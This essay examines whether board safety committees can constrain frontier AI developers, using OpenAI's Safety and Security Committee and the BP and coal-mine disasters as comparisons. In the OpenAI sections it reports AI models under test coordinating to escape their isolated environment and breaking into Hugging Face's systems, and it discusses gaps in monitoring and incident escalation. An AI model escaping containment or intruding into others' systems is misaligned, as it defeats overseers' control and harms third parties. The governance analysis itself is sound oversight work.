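# Can board safety committees constrain a frontier AI developer?

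## Board safety committees and the decisions they oversee

A board safety committee is a small group of company directors to whom the full board delegates oversight of safety. Oil, mining and chemical companies had such committees long before large AI models existed, and some of those companies had disasters despite them. The committees are still unusual among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety rules of 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver, though Anthropic had no designated committee. The chief executives of most of the 12 developers kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

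The best-known board safety committee is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model. Whether such a committee can change what a developer does against its managers' wishes depends first on how boards generally work.

### How a board works

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive. Rutherford (2002) sets out the standard theory of this arrangement in *Understanding the Agency Relationship Between Boards of Directors and CEOs*. In this theory, owners give up control to the chief executive, and the board has to make sure the chief executive acts in the owners' interest. Much of the difficulty is that the chief executive knows far more than the owners do.

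Non-executive directors, unlike executive directors, have no management job at the company. They count as independent if they also have no other material tie to it, such as a large contract. Most have other work and meet a few times a year. Bvalco's *The Vital Role of Non-Executive Directors in Corporate Governance*, a consultancy's guide, describes their role as supporting and challenging the executives, which sometimes means saying no and occasionally means replacing the chief executive. Nobody else inside the company can do that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes this the main argument for board oversight of AI risk, since senior managers with no board above them can chase short-term performance and ignore the dangers.

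A full board has too much to cover, so it delegates some subjects to committees: one for the accounts, one for executive pay, and in hazardous industries often one for safety. A charter sets out each committee's duties, powers, membership and access to information. If the charter requires the committee's approval for a decision, the committee can block it, but a committee that may only "review" the decision has to take its objection to the full board, where the chief executive usually has a seat.

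Then there is the matter of what the directors know. Managers write most of the papers that directors read. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which Bvalco's *Difficult decisions* quotes, makes the chair responsible for seeing that directors get "accurate, timely and clear information", but the chair has to get it from the company too. Few companies give directors permanent staff of their own, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Closing the Information Gap* (2019). OpenAI's committee seems to be in the usual position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September that the SSC consists of part-time board members and that it could find no public evidence of any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. (OpenAI may have provided some without announcing it.)

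Some writers do not see this gap as a defect. Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond (2016), in *Should Non-Executive Directors Know as Much as Managers?*, accept that managers sometimes deliberately withhold information and that this leads to governance failures, but they observe that most boards still work well. Board Agenda's *Why do most boards work well* goes further and calls the gap necessary for an effective board, because managers who must account for themselves to outsiders have to spell out things that would otherwise stay implicit. That seems right for matters on the agenda, but it is much less reassuring about a hazard that no manager has raised with the board.

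### A warning on its way up

Some time before the summer of 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

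The e-mails went straight to the top of management. Most warnings start lower down and have more people to get past.

Someone who notices a problem has to decide whether to speak up. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote an open letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is one side of a dispute, but employees in any workplace, such as a refinery engineer who distrusts a pressure gauge, have to weigh the same risk.

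The team leader then has to summarise the findings. If an evaluator writes that the team could not rule out a model breaking out of its test environment, the summary might read "no evidence of breakout". Both statements are true, but only the first would worry a director. Similarly, in a plant, "the level gauge on this tower is unreliable" can become "one instrument overdue for maintenance".

When something goes wrong, an incident team grades it and decides whom to tell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, provides for "notifying appropriate internal teams" at this point but includes no step for telling the board. An incident that receives a low grade can go no further. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, responders in late June linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations and advised that stopping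 it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC.

The heads of safety, security and research sit above the incident team, as does OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations on risks and safeguards. A reorganisation can cut a reporting line at this level or remove the one person who would have pursued a concern. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The top executives are at the next level. They have a launch date to meet, and they stopped the two employees' warning.

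If it had gone further, it would still have needed a place in the committee's papers, which management and the company's lawyers prepare, and on an agenda with perhaps a dozen other items. The committee's chair would then have condensed it again for the full board.

Companies can give the board information that has not passed through senior management. Internal auditors, for example, work inside the company but report to the board's audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that such auditors could give an AI developer's board a truer picture of risk and give whistleblowers a point of contact. But internal auditors may lack the technical expertise, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* concedes. Outside specialists can fill some of that gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research,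 Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to work inside the company as independent assessors. Having safety claims checked by people who do not report to the managers making them is called independent assurance. Its value to a board committee depends heavily on whether those people can bring their findings to the directors without a manager editing them.

### What the directors count

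Even a candid report can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Industrial safety specialists distinguish personal safety, which concerns everyday injuries such as a fall from a ladder, from process safety, which concerns rare, catastrophic failures such as an overfilled tank that catches fire and explodes. A site can be very good at one and bad at the other. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns in its guidance on safety metrics that the rate of lost-time injuries does not show whether a process safety problem is developing.

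Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as the number of gas leaks last year. Leading indicators measure whether safeguards are working before harm occurs, such as the share of pressure-relief valves that passed inspection on schedule. People often confuse this distinction with the one between personal and process safety. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, shows that the two distinctions are independent, so each kind of safety has both leading and lagging indicators. He complains that even the panel that examined BP's refineries after the Texas City explosion seemed at times to confuse them. A board that replaces its injury count with a measure of ladder training gains a leading indicator of personal safety, but still has no information about whether its tanks are safe. IChemE also cautions that leading indicators give managers a chance to act early but do not predict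 the future.

The same distinctions apply fairly well to AI. A low rate of offensive answers from a chatbot, like a low injury rate, is worth having, but it is weak evidence about whether a model under test could attack another company. The number of unauthorised intrusions by models is a lagging indicator. A leading indicator might be the share of test runs with monitoring switched on, or how quickly staff deal with alarms. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity, and admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Directors who had received a monthly figure for that coverage could have asked about the gap before July.

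### Decisions from training to withdrawal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "development" for designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding safeguards to it, and "deployment" for releasing it to certain users or applying it to real tasks. Deployment can therefore happen entirely inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Managers make separate decisions at each stage, and a committee that oversees only external releases would miss most of them.

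| Stage | What managers decide | Does a committee that reviews only releases see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to start a training run, continue it, pause it or resume it | No |
| Testing | How tightly to confine and monitor a model whose abilities nobody yet knows | No |
| Internal use | Whether staff may put the model to work, and which company systems it can reach | No |
| Release | Whether, when and to whom to offer it, and with which safeguards | Yes |
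| Withdrawal | Whether to restrict the model or take it back after problems appear | Only if its remit continues after launch |

Much of what went wrong in 2026 falls in the rows marked "no". According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's employees chose how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it, what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume, in the lead-up to the Hugging Face break-in. None of these was a release decision. Internal use can also reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to one model after problems that its earlier tests had missed, then restored it in limited form. A release may also be hard to stop by the time a committee considers it, because the developer has paid for the training and its own staff may have been relying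 on the model for months.

Frontier safety frameworks and safety cases are supposed to constrain these decisions. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's main one is its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and bars deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. A safety case, by contrast, covers one particular system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given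 context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on those guidelines for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, the training team responds, and senior leaders then review the case, each with a veto over the run. These vetoes belong to managers rather than the SSC, though the SSC may see the documents.

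### What it means to constrain a developer

A committee constrains a developer when it delays, changes or stops a decision that management would otherwise have carried out. Showing this requires evidence of what management planned and evidence that the committee caused the change. A dated launch plan together with minutes recording a refusal would be enough, as would sworn testimony or the findings of an official investigation. A charter alone would not be enough, because it shows only that the committee has the power to intervene.

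Committees also advise, ratify and review, which is useful but falls short of constraint. An advisory committee gives opinions that managers remain free to reject, and the record will show its recommendations followed by someone else's decision. A committee ratifies when it approves what managers have already settled. The signs are papers that arrive days before a launch and a long run of approvals without amendment. Such a run can also mean that managers have learned to bring only proposals that will pass. That would be real constraint, but it leaves hardly any trace, so establishing it requires witnesses. A committee reviews when it examines a decision after its effects are known, as the SSC was to do by overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A review counts as constraint only if it alters a later decision.

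OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows how easily a developer's own restraint can be mistaken for constraint by a safety committee. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. A strong safety committee might force such decisions, but OpenAI presented the pause as its own choice and credited no committee. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that staff in the safety, security and research teams have a continuing duty to stop a run when an alarm goes unexplained. On this evidence, OpenAI restrained itself, which is good news but does not show that a committee constrained it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the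 world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a reasonable standard for their safety committees too.

### Information, authority and independence

Three conditions make constraint possible, and a committee that lacks any one of them will struggle to make up for it with the others.

Directors need accurate information about the danger while they can still affect the decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* quotes a study that ties useful oversight to the "quality, timeliness and credibility" of the information a board receives. In practice, one looks for leading indicators of catastrophic failure, directors or staff who can understand them, and at least one source of information that management does not control. Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system for central risks.

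A committee has authority if it has the formal power to halt work at the stage where the danger arises and some means of enforcing a refusal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets the SSC review decisions and require reports, and provides that the board "may reverse a decision". Reversal is weaker than prior approval because somebody has to notice the decision first, and some decisions cannot be undone. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The committee's authority also depends on who can overrule it or remove its members.

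Directors are independent if they can reject a decision without damaging their own jobs, wealth or business. Formal rules cover only some of the ties that matter. Not For Private Gain noted that two directors who had recently joined both the nonprofit's and the company's boards at OpenAI run firms that are significant OpenAI customers. Neither is an OpenAI manager, and a customer may well want a safer product, but it may also want the next model on time.

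## BP: Texas City in 2005 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010

BP already had a board committee that monitored safety when its refinery at Texas City, Texas, exploded in March 2005, killing 15 people. Two investigations criticised the board's oversight, and BP responded by giving the committee a wider role, more information and an outside expert. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Because the reforms came between the two disasters, BP's record is a rough test of whether strengthening a committee is enough.

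### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed about 8 feet, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. Relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a drum and stack that vented into the air without a flare to burn it off. Flammable liquid shot out of the stack and exploded at 1:20. The blast injured 180 people and wrecked work trailers near the unit.

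The refinery's hazard studies had missed the possibility that an overfilled tower could send liquid out of the stack. Staff therefore did not class the tower's level instruments as critical or give them priority for maintenance. Even a well-informed board member who asked what share of the refinery's critical instruments had passed their tests would have received a figure that excluded them.

There were many other warnings. Three workers had died at the site in 2004. BP executives nonetheless told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25 per cent, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. A few weeks before the explosion, the refinery's leaders asked a consultancy, the Telos Group, why safety was so hard to manage there. The consultants answered that they had never seen an organisation change its leaders so often in so short a time. Texas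 City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

The Texas City plant's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, which made it one of the safer plants in the industry by the usual measure. But that rate mostly reflected personal safety, and the danger at Texas City was in process safety.

### How the Baker Panel investigated

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) gives the fullest account of what BP's directors knew. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker. BP formed it in October 2005 at the urging of the Chemical Safety Board. Its 11 members included process safety engineers, a union safety specialist and a former director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

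The panel toured all five of BP's US refineries and held a public meeting near each one. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and read over 340,000 pages of documents. They also surveyed employees and contractors about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 (72 per cent) replied. The panel's technical consultants examined four of the refineries. At Texas City, where another firm was already carrying out an audit for the workplace safety regulator, the panel relied on that audit and had the right to send its own consultants to observe.

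BP's chief executive appointed the panel's members, who had to be free of material ties to the company. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame. BP's lawyers sat in on the interviews with senior managers, but not those with hourly workers. More importantly for board oversight, the panel never met the board. It relied on management's reports to the committee, parts of the committee's minutes and a presentation by BP's corporate secretary. We therefore know much more about what managers wrote to the directors than about what the directors asked them.

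### What management told the committee

BP's board let its chief executive run the company within written limits, one of which forbade exposing workers to unsafe conditions. The committee, then called the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, monitored whether the chief executive kept to the safety limits.

The committee's information came up through several layers of management. According to the Baker Panel, each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report, and the refining division combined these into one report on its refineries worldwide. The larger refining and marketing business combined that report with information on its other activities, and head office did the same for the whole group before reporting to the committee. By the time the report reached the head of refining and marketing, it no longer gave separate figures for each refinery.

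The committee still learned about individual accidents, and some of the warnings it received were blunt. This is a selection from the annual reports that the panel read:

| Year covered | A warning to the committee | A reassurance to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Three serious incidents at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland; process safety is one of three key risks | Deaths down 38%; injuries causing lost working days down 17% |
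| 2001 | Texas City has had a major outage related to plant integrity; equipment failure "remains a high risk issue" | Safety performance in the industry's top quartile |
| 2002 | No business segment has completed all the actions arising from its own incidents | Workforce deaths down 25%; lost-day injuries down 20% |
| 2003 | The group is applying its process safety standard inconsistently | Safety, measured by injury frequency, up 16% |
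| 2004 | "No material improvement" in widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules | Safety, measured by injury frequency, up 6% |
| 2005 | Breaches of internal standards and poor tracking of unfinished actions | Apart from Texas City, performance in line with the improving trend |

Year after year, the directors read that equipment might fail and that fewer workers were getting hurt. It is easy to see why the second message was more convincing. The injury rates were accurate and BP really had improved them. They also gave the directors a number to follow from one year to the next, whereas most of the bad news came as prose, usually with a new standard or programme that management said would deal with it. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. (It was describing the company as a whole, so applying this to the directors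 is an inference from what they read.)

The committee nearly received better safety figures. In the report for 2002, management said it would start monitoring overdue inspections and "loss of containment", meaning leaks and spills from equipment. The next year's report included neither figure. Instead, management told the directors that major incidents across the group had fallen from 63 to 37. The panel objected that process accidents are too rare for year-to-year comparisons to mean much. A director who had kept the previous year's report could have asked about the missing inspection figures, but the panel's account does not show whether anyone did.

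The missing numbers would have been worrying. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks increased every year at BP's Toledo refinery, as did overdue inspections at its Whiting refinery in Indiana. Reports from Texas City described a deteriorating plant. The panel could not establish whether top executives had not received this information or had received it and failed to act.

Sometimes the information did not leave the unit. In March 2006, a year after the explosion, the panel's consultants found pressure building up between safety devices on a tower at Whiting and judged it an imminent hazard. For two years, operators had recorded abnormal readings for seven of the eight devices in their quarterly logs. BP corrected the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

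The weakness of injury rates was already known. After the Grangemouth incidents in 2000, investigators had criticised BP for "incorrect assumptions about performance based on lost time accident frequencies", and the company was still making those assumptions five years later.

### What the investigators asked of the board

In January 2007, the Baker Panel reported a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company believed they worked. Management was responsible for building an effective system, but the panel found that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management did so. The panel stated that this was not a finding that the directors had broken the law.

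It wanted the board to monitor leading and lagging indicators of process safety. To get BP started within six months, it proposed a temporary index that would count fires, explosions, hazardous releases and the resulting injuries, with each death counting as ten. BP would divide the total by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000, about the number of hours 100 employees work in a year. A refinery with 32 counts in 800,000 hours would score 8.0. The US injury rate uses the same 200,000 hours, so directors could have compared the two figures.

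The panel also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report to the board every year on BP's progress, and BP would publish the report. Finally, the panel recommended that the board work out what expertise it needed to challenge information from managers.

The Chemical Safety Board's final report, two months later, was harsher. The agency concluded that the chief executive and the board "did not exercise effective safety oversight", and it blamed decisions at the top of the group to cut budgets despite serious safety deficiencies at Texas City. It also noted that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and called on BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with that background and put that person on the committee.

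BP chose to have the panel's monitor rather than the agency's director. A monitor can bring the board information that managers have not edited. A director also has a vote, takes part in board discussions of budgets and executive pay, and can tell colleagues in private that an answer from management makes no sense.

### The committee after 2005

BP had reconstituted the committee in 2006 as the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. In 2007 BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive who had served on the Baker Panel, as the independent expert. Wilson reported to the committee's chair, so the findings did not have to pass through management. The company had also set up a board to oversee its US operations and a system to keep the main board better informed about refinery safety, according to Claims Journal (2007).

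Executives also formed a Group Operational Risk Committee at the top of the company. After Wilson's appointment, BP created the "Orange Book", a set of process safety indicators that the board committee received every quarter. The company began moving its sites to a single set of operating rules, the Operating Management System. According to BP's annual report for 2009, all of its refineries and petrochemical plants and 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites were using the system by the end of that year.

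On paper, this was a large improvement. The committee had moved from an annual summary that relied heavily on injury rates to quarterly indicators meant to measure process safety, and it had an expert to help interpret them.

But the expert's job did not extend to drilling. BP had engaged Wilson to assess its progress on the panel's recommendations, and the panel's charter had covered only BP's five US refineries. The published annual reports were to have the same scope. The committee's own remit was much wider. Before 2005 it had received reports on accidents elsewhere in the group, including one at an oil operation in Egypt, and BP later expanded its role to health and safety risks of all types. The committee was therefore responsible for overseeing offshore drilling, but it had to rely much more heavily on management for information about it.

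An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. After an accident with a released model, it might hire assessors to examine released models and leave training and testing to the same managers.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon were preparing to close the Macondo well temporarily when it blew out. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17, and the rig sank. BP operated the well, and Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig.

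The U.S. Chemical Safety Board returned to BP's board in the third volume of *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). On the day of the blowout, BP still had no independent director with a background in refinery operations and process safety, three years after the agency had asked for one. No independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling either. The agency thought this could leave members "wholly reliant on an employee of the company" to tell them what the Orange Book left out, and it considered the book's indicators limited. It was more cautious about whether a director with drilling experience would have made a difference, calling that "a legitimate question".

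The new operating rules had little effect at Macondo. The agency found that BP's introduction of the rules lagged behind the planning and drilling of the well, that BP had not carried out its process for assessing major accident risks there, and that it had not used its contracts to extend the rules to hired rigs. In 2008, BP had considered setting out in detail how it and its Gulf of Mexico drilling contractors would divide responsibility for each safety barrier, but it did not go ahead.

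Meanwhile, BP was still using the old measures. Its 2009 annual report gave shareholders three safety-related indicators: injuries, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the injury rate had improved by 20 per cent in a year. Managers' individual performance contracts rewarded drilling speed and completed wells more than safety, and the safety rewards were mostly for avoiding everyday injuries. Investigators had criticised BP for this emphasis after Grangemouth and again after Texas City.

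Transocean's board was in a worse position. Its Health, Safety and Environment Committee met once in 2010, while its audit committee met 17 times. That year the company lost the Deepwater Horizon rig and, by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's count, 11 employees. The executive compensation committee, not the safety committee, set the safety targets for bonuses. Safety made up 20 per cent of the bonus formula and financial results 70 per cent. The safety part counted injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects, and on these measures 2010 was the best year in Transocean's history. The company paid bonuses accordingly, and its chief executive apologised after a public outcry.

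This evidence about the two boards is limited because the agency judged them largely by what they told shareholders, and directors may see much that never appears in an annual report. Transocean also refused to cooperate with the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). The National Commission, which President Obama set up, found in January 2011 that mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, revealed systematic failures in risk management and put the whole industry's safety culture in doubt. In its own summary of the key findings, carried in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, BP said more mildly that the accident had several causes and involved several companies.

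### Whether the committee made a difference

A sympathetic reading is that BP's committee was effective in the area it focused on. After Texas City it concentrated on refineries, which improved, and the next disaster happened offshore, where the committee had neither an expert nor good indicators. BP's own figures offer some support for this reading, as Hayward wrote that reported major incidents in refining and marketing had fallen by 90 per cent since 2005.

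That percentage is weak evidence, however, because BP did not publish the number of incidents behind it, and the Baker Panel had already warned against reading much into counts of rare events. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reported more damaging findings at Texas City. When it inspected the refinery again in 2009, it recorded 439 "willful" violations. It also warned that, four years after the explosion, BP had not finished working out which alarms in each unit were critical to process safety. A very similar failure had left the tower's level instruments off the priority list in 2005. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for not correcting earlier violations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that "little changed in BP's management of Texas City".

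Texas City was the refinery the committee and its expert had most reason to watch. OSHA's inspectors were looking for regulatory violations, which are an imperfect measure of explosion risk, and some of BP's other refineries may have done better. But if a committee with quarterly indicators and an independent expert could not get the alarms at Texas City fixed in four years, the reforms had not given it much influence over the plant.

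The harsher reading is that the committee was never able to affect operations. Neither the Baker Panel nor the Chemical Safety Board described any occasion when the committee stopped, delayed or changed something that management intended to do. The committee's job was to monitor, and executives made the important decisions, such as the 25 per cent budget cut at Texas City. But the panel saw only parts of the committee's minutes, so its report could have missed an intervention.

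BP's board had some power to constrain the company. It could replace the chief executive, and its goals shaped managers' targets. The directors could have required BP to assess each well's major accident risks before drilling, or to apply its operating rules to every hired rig. Those decisions came months before the blowout, so a quarterly meeting could have considered them, though the directors could hardly have intervened on the night. Similarly, an AI developer's committee cannot step in when a model starts attacking another company's computers during an overnight test, but it can forbid overnight tests without working monitors.

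The harsher reading fits more of the evidence, although the committee was weak more because it didn't know where to use its legal power than because it had too little. The directors relied on management for most of their information, and too few of them had the background to see what was missing. The investigators did not mainly blame conflicts of interest among the directors.

### What BP did afterwards

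After Macondo, BP created a Safety and Operational Risk division to provide independent oversight of operational decisions involving safety. The division reported directly to the new chief executive, Bob Dudley, so it was part of management, not the board. Dudley also ordered a review of pay across the company to ensure it rewarded safe behaviour. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that BP was developing more comprehensive indicators for offshore work, which suggests that the committee lacked adequate ones in 2010. The agency later found that BP's reporting to shareholders about major hazards had become more complete, particularly from 2011. Transocean added process safety events to its bonus scheme.

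The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's request for a director with process safety expertise stayed open for nine years. In its Macondo volume, dated April 2016, the agency criticised BP for not having met the request by 2010. In May 2016 it closed the request as an "acceptable alternative action". It said that BP had by then added several directors with relevant expertise, that the committee was regularly reviewing leading and lagging indicators, and that a refinery expert was still advising the committee. The agency later counted 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations as successfully closed, including all of those to BP. The one still open was addressed to OSHA.

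Outside monitors found improvement in how BP governed safety. But the agency based its decision on the recommendation about the director on a review of measures that BP had submitted, and it said only that BP "appears to have" met the recommendation's intent. That is reasonable evidence that the committee was better equipped in 2016 than in 2010. The agency did not examine whether the committee had ever made BP's managers do something they did not want to do.

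## Upper Big Branch and Pike River: two coal mines whose boards had safety committees

In 2010, explosions at two coal mines each killed 29 people. The first was at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April, and the second was at Pike River Coal's mine on the West Coast of New Zealand on 19 November. Both companies had a board committee for safety. BP's committee oversaw an entire oil company and knew little about drilling, but these boards oversaw coal companies and could understand the danger of a methane explosion without expert help. Massey's directors continued to support a chief executive who fought the safety regulators, while Pike River's directors left safety to their managers and rarely checked.

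### The explosion at Upper Big Branch

Cutting coal releases methane and produces coal dust, which can carry an explosion through an entire mine. The usual precautions are cheap and old. Fans blow the gas away, water sprays cool the cutting machines, and crews spread crushed limestone, known as rock dust, to keep the coal dust from burning.

On 5 April, the mine's longwall shearer, a machine that cuts coal with large rotating drums, had worn bits and was missing seven water sprays. The federal mine safety agency, MSHA, concluded that the bits probably struck sandstone and ignited a small amount of methane. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of gas, which exploded and set off the coal dust. The dust explosion killed miners as far as 5,000 feet away.

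West Virginia's governor asked J. Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, to lead an independent inquiry. McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), in *Upper Big Branch*, found that the company had assigned only one two-man crew to rock dusting, and that the crew did it part-time with faulty equipment. The explosion travelled more than two miles through the mine. In the ten days before the disaster, mine examiners had repeatedly requested more rock dust for parts of the mine, and the crew had completed 11 per cent of the requests.

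Claims Journal reported that Massey blamed gas seeping through a crack in the mine floor. MSHA agreed that the methane probably came from the floor, but found that the evidence did not fit a massive inrush of gas. It concluded that enough rock dust would have stopped the first, local explosion from spreading.

### The 2008 settlement

Two years earlier, Massey's directors had promised to improve their oversight of safety to settle a lawsuit. In January 2006 a fire at the company's Aracoma mine had killed two miners after managers removed ventilation walls that would have kept smoke out of the escape route. The next year the Manville Personal Injury Trust, a stockholder, sued chief executive Don Blankenship and other directors and officers for failing to make Massey obey safety and environmental laws. A West Virginia court approved the settlement in June 2008.

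Strine (2011), the Delaware judge who later reviewed Massey's record in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, describes the settlement's main term. Massey had to form a Safety and Environmental Committee of the board to monitor compliance with mine safety laws and report on it to the full board every quarter. Strine mentions no power for the committee to halt mining. The law firm Motley Rice lists other terms, including new vice presidents for safety practices and for environmental practices and an annual report to shareholders on social responsibility.

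Massey had made a similar promise in 2005, when it agreed to reform its governance to settle an earlier stockholder lawsuit. Vernon Mercier, another stockholder, objected that the 2008 settlement only changed procedures and that the directors had agreed to it to protect themselves from liability. Mercier later alleged that they were not keeping to its terms. Faber (2009), in *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al*, dismissed Mercier's lawsuit in September 2009, so these claims remained allegations.

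Mercier's complaint, filed in December 2008, is nevertheless useful because it names the committee's members. It lists seven of the ten directors:

| Member | Relevant background, where the complaint gives it |
|---|---|
| James Crawford | Former chief executive of another coal company; also on Massey's pay committee |
| Stanley Suboleski | Massey's interim chief operating officer until 2003 |
| Daniel Moore | Chairman of a car dealership group that sold Massey's subsidiaries $241,296 of vehicles and services in 2006; also on the pay committee |
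| Robert Foglesong | Also on the pay committee |
| E. Gordon Gee | Director since 2000 |
| Richard Gabrys | Director since 2007 |
| Barbara Judge | Director since 2008 |

(One passage of the complaint adds Baxter Phillips, Massey's president. It also treats longer-serving members as having sat on the committee when earlier warnings arrived, so the settlement may have expanded an existing committee.)

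This committee had more relevant expertise than BP's. Crawford had run a coal company, and Suboleski knew Massey's operations as a former executive, though former executives may find it hard to accept that their old company is dangerous. The committee's seven members also made up a majority of the ten-person board, so they could have outvoted Blankenship on any matter before it.

### Blankenship's control of Massey

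Blankenship was chief executive and chairman from 2000 until the end of 2010. Strine called him "a high profile and dominant CEO", and a senior subordinate described his management style as "autocratic". Blankenship made decisions "large and small" about how individual mines complied with regulations. To improve compliance, a committee would therefore have had to change his mind or take some of those decisions away from him.

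In October 2005, Blankenship wrote to the superintendents of Massey's underground mines, telling them to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal", such as building overcasts, because "coal pays the bills". Overcasts carry air over a mine tunnel, and a ventilation system depends on them. Days later, Blankenship wrote again to say that the instruction did not mean safety came second.

The Aracoma fire came three months after the first memo. Six days before the fire, a troubleshooter whom Blankenship had sent to the mine warned that its managers were writing in their safety reports that everything was fine when it was not. According to press reports that Strine cited, Blankenship took no action on the warning. A safety committee badly needs someone like this troubleshooter, who will visit a mine and compare what is there with what the managers have written.

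In 2006 an investment fund, Third Point, won two seats on the board after criticising Blankenship's pay and management. According to Mercier's complaint, two days after the new directors joined, the board enlarged itself and added Crawford, which diluted their influence. They resigned after a year and complained publicly about the company's leadership. Mercier also alleged that the pay committee, on which Crawford, Moore and Foglesong sat, had helped Blankenship earn more than $44.5 million over three years.

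Testimony from Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, is more reliable evidence because it came from Blankenship's own side. Inman said that Massey had almost never met its financial projections over ten years. Strine observed that the directors had kept the same management through those missed projections and the company's legal and safety troubles. He thought this lent some support to the stockholders' view that Blankenship had the board "under [his] thumb".

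### What the mine's records left out

The committee was to report on compliance, which meant relying on somebody's records. McAteer and colleagues and MSHA found serious faults in most of the records at Upper Big Branch:

| Record | Who used it | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Official examination book | Inspectors and miners | Foremen left out hazards, and examiners skipped some inspections |
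| Internal production and maintenance books | Management only | They listed hazards missing from the official book, including the removal of water sprays from the shearer |
| Production reports | Managers, all the way up to headquarters, every 30 minutes | A foreman who stopped work because of bad air had to write only "downtime" |
| Injury and accident reports | Regulators | The mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported |

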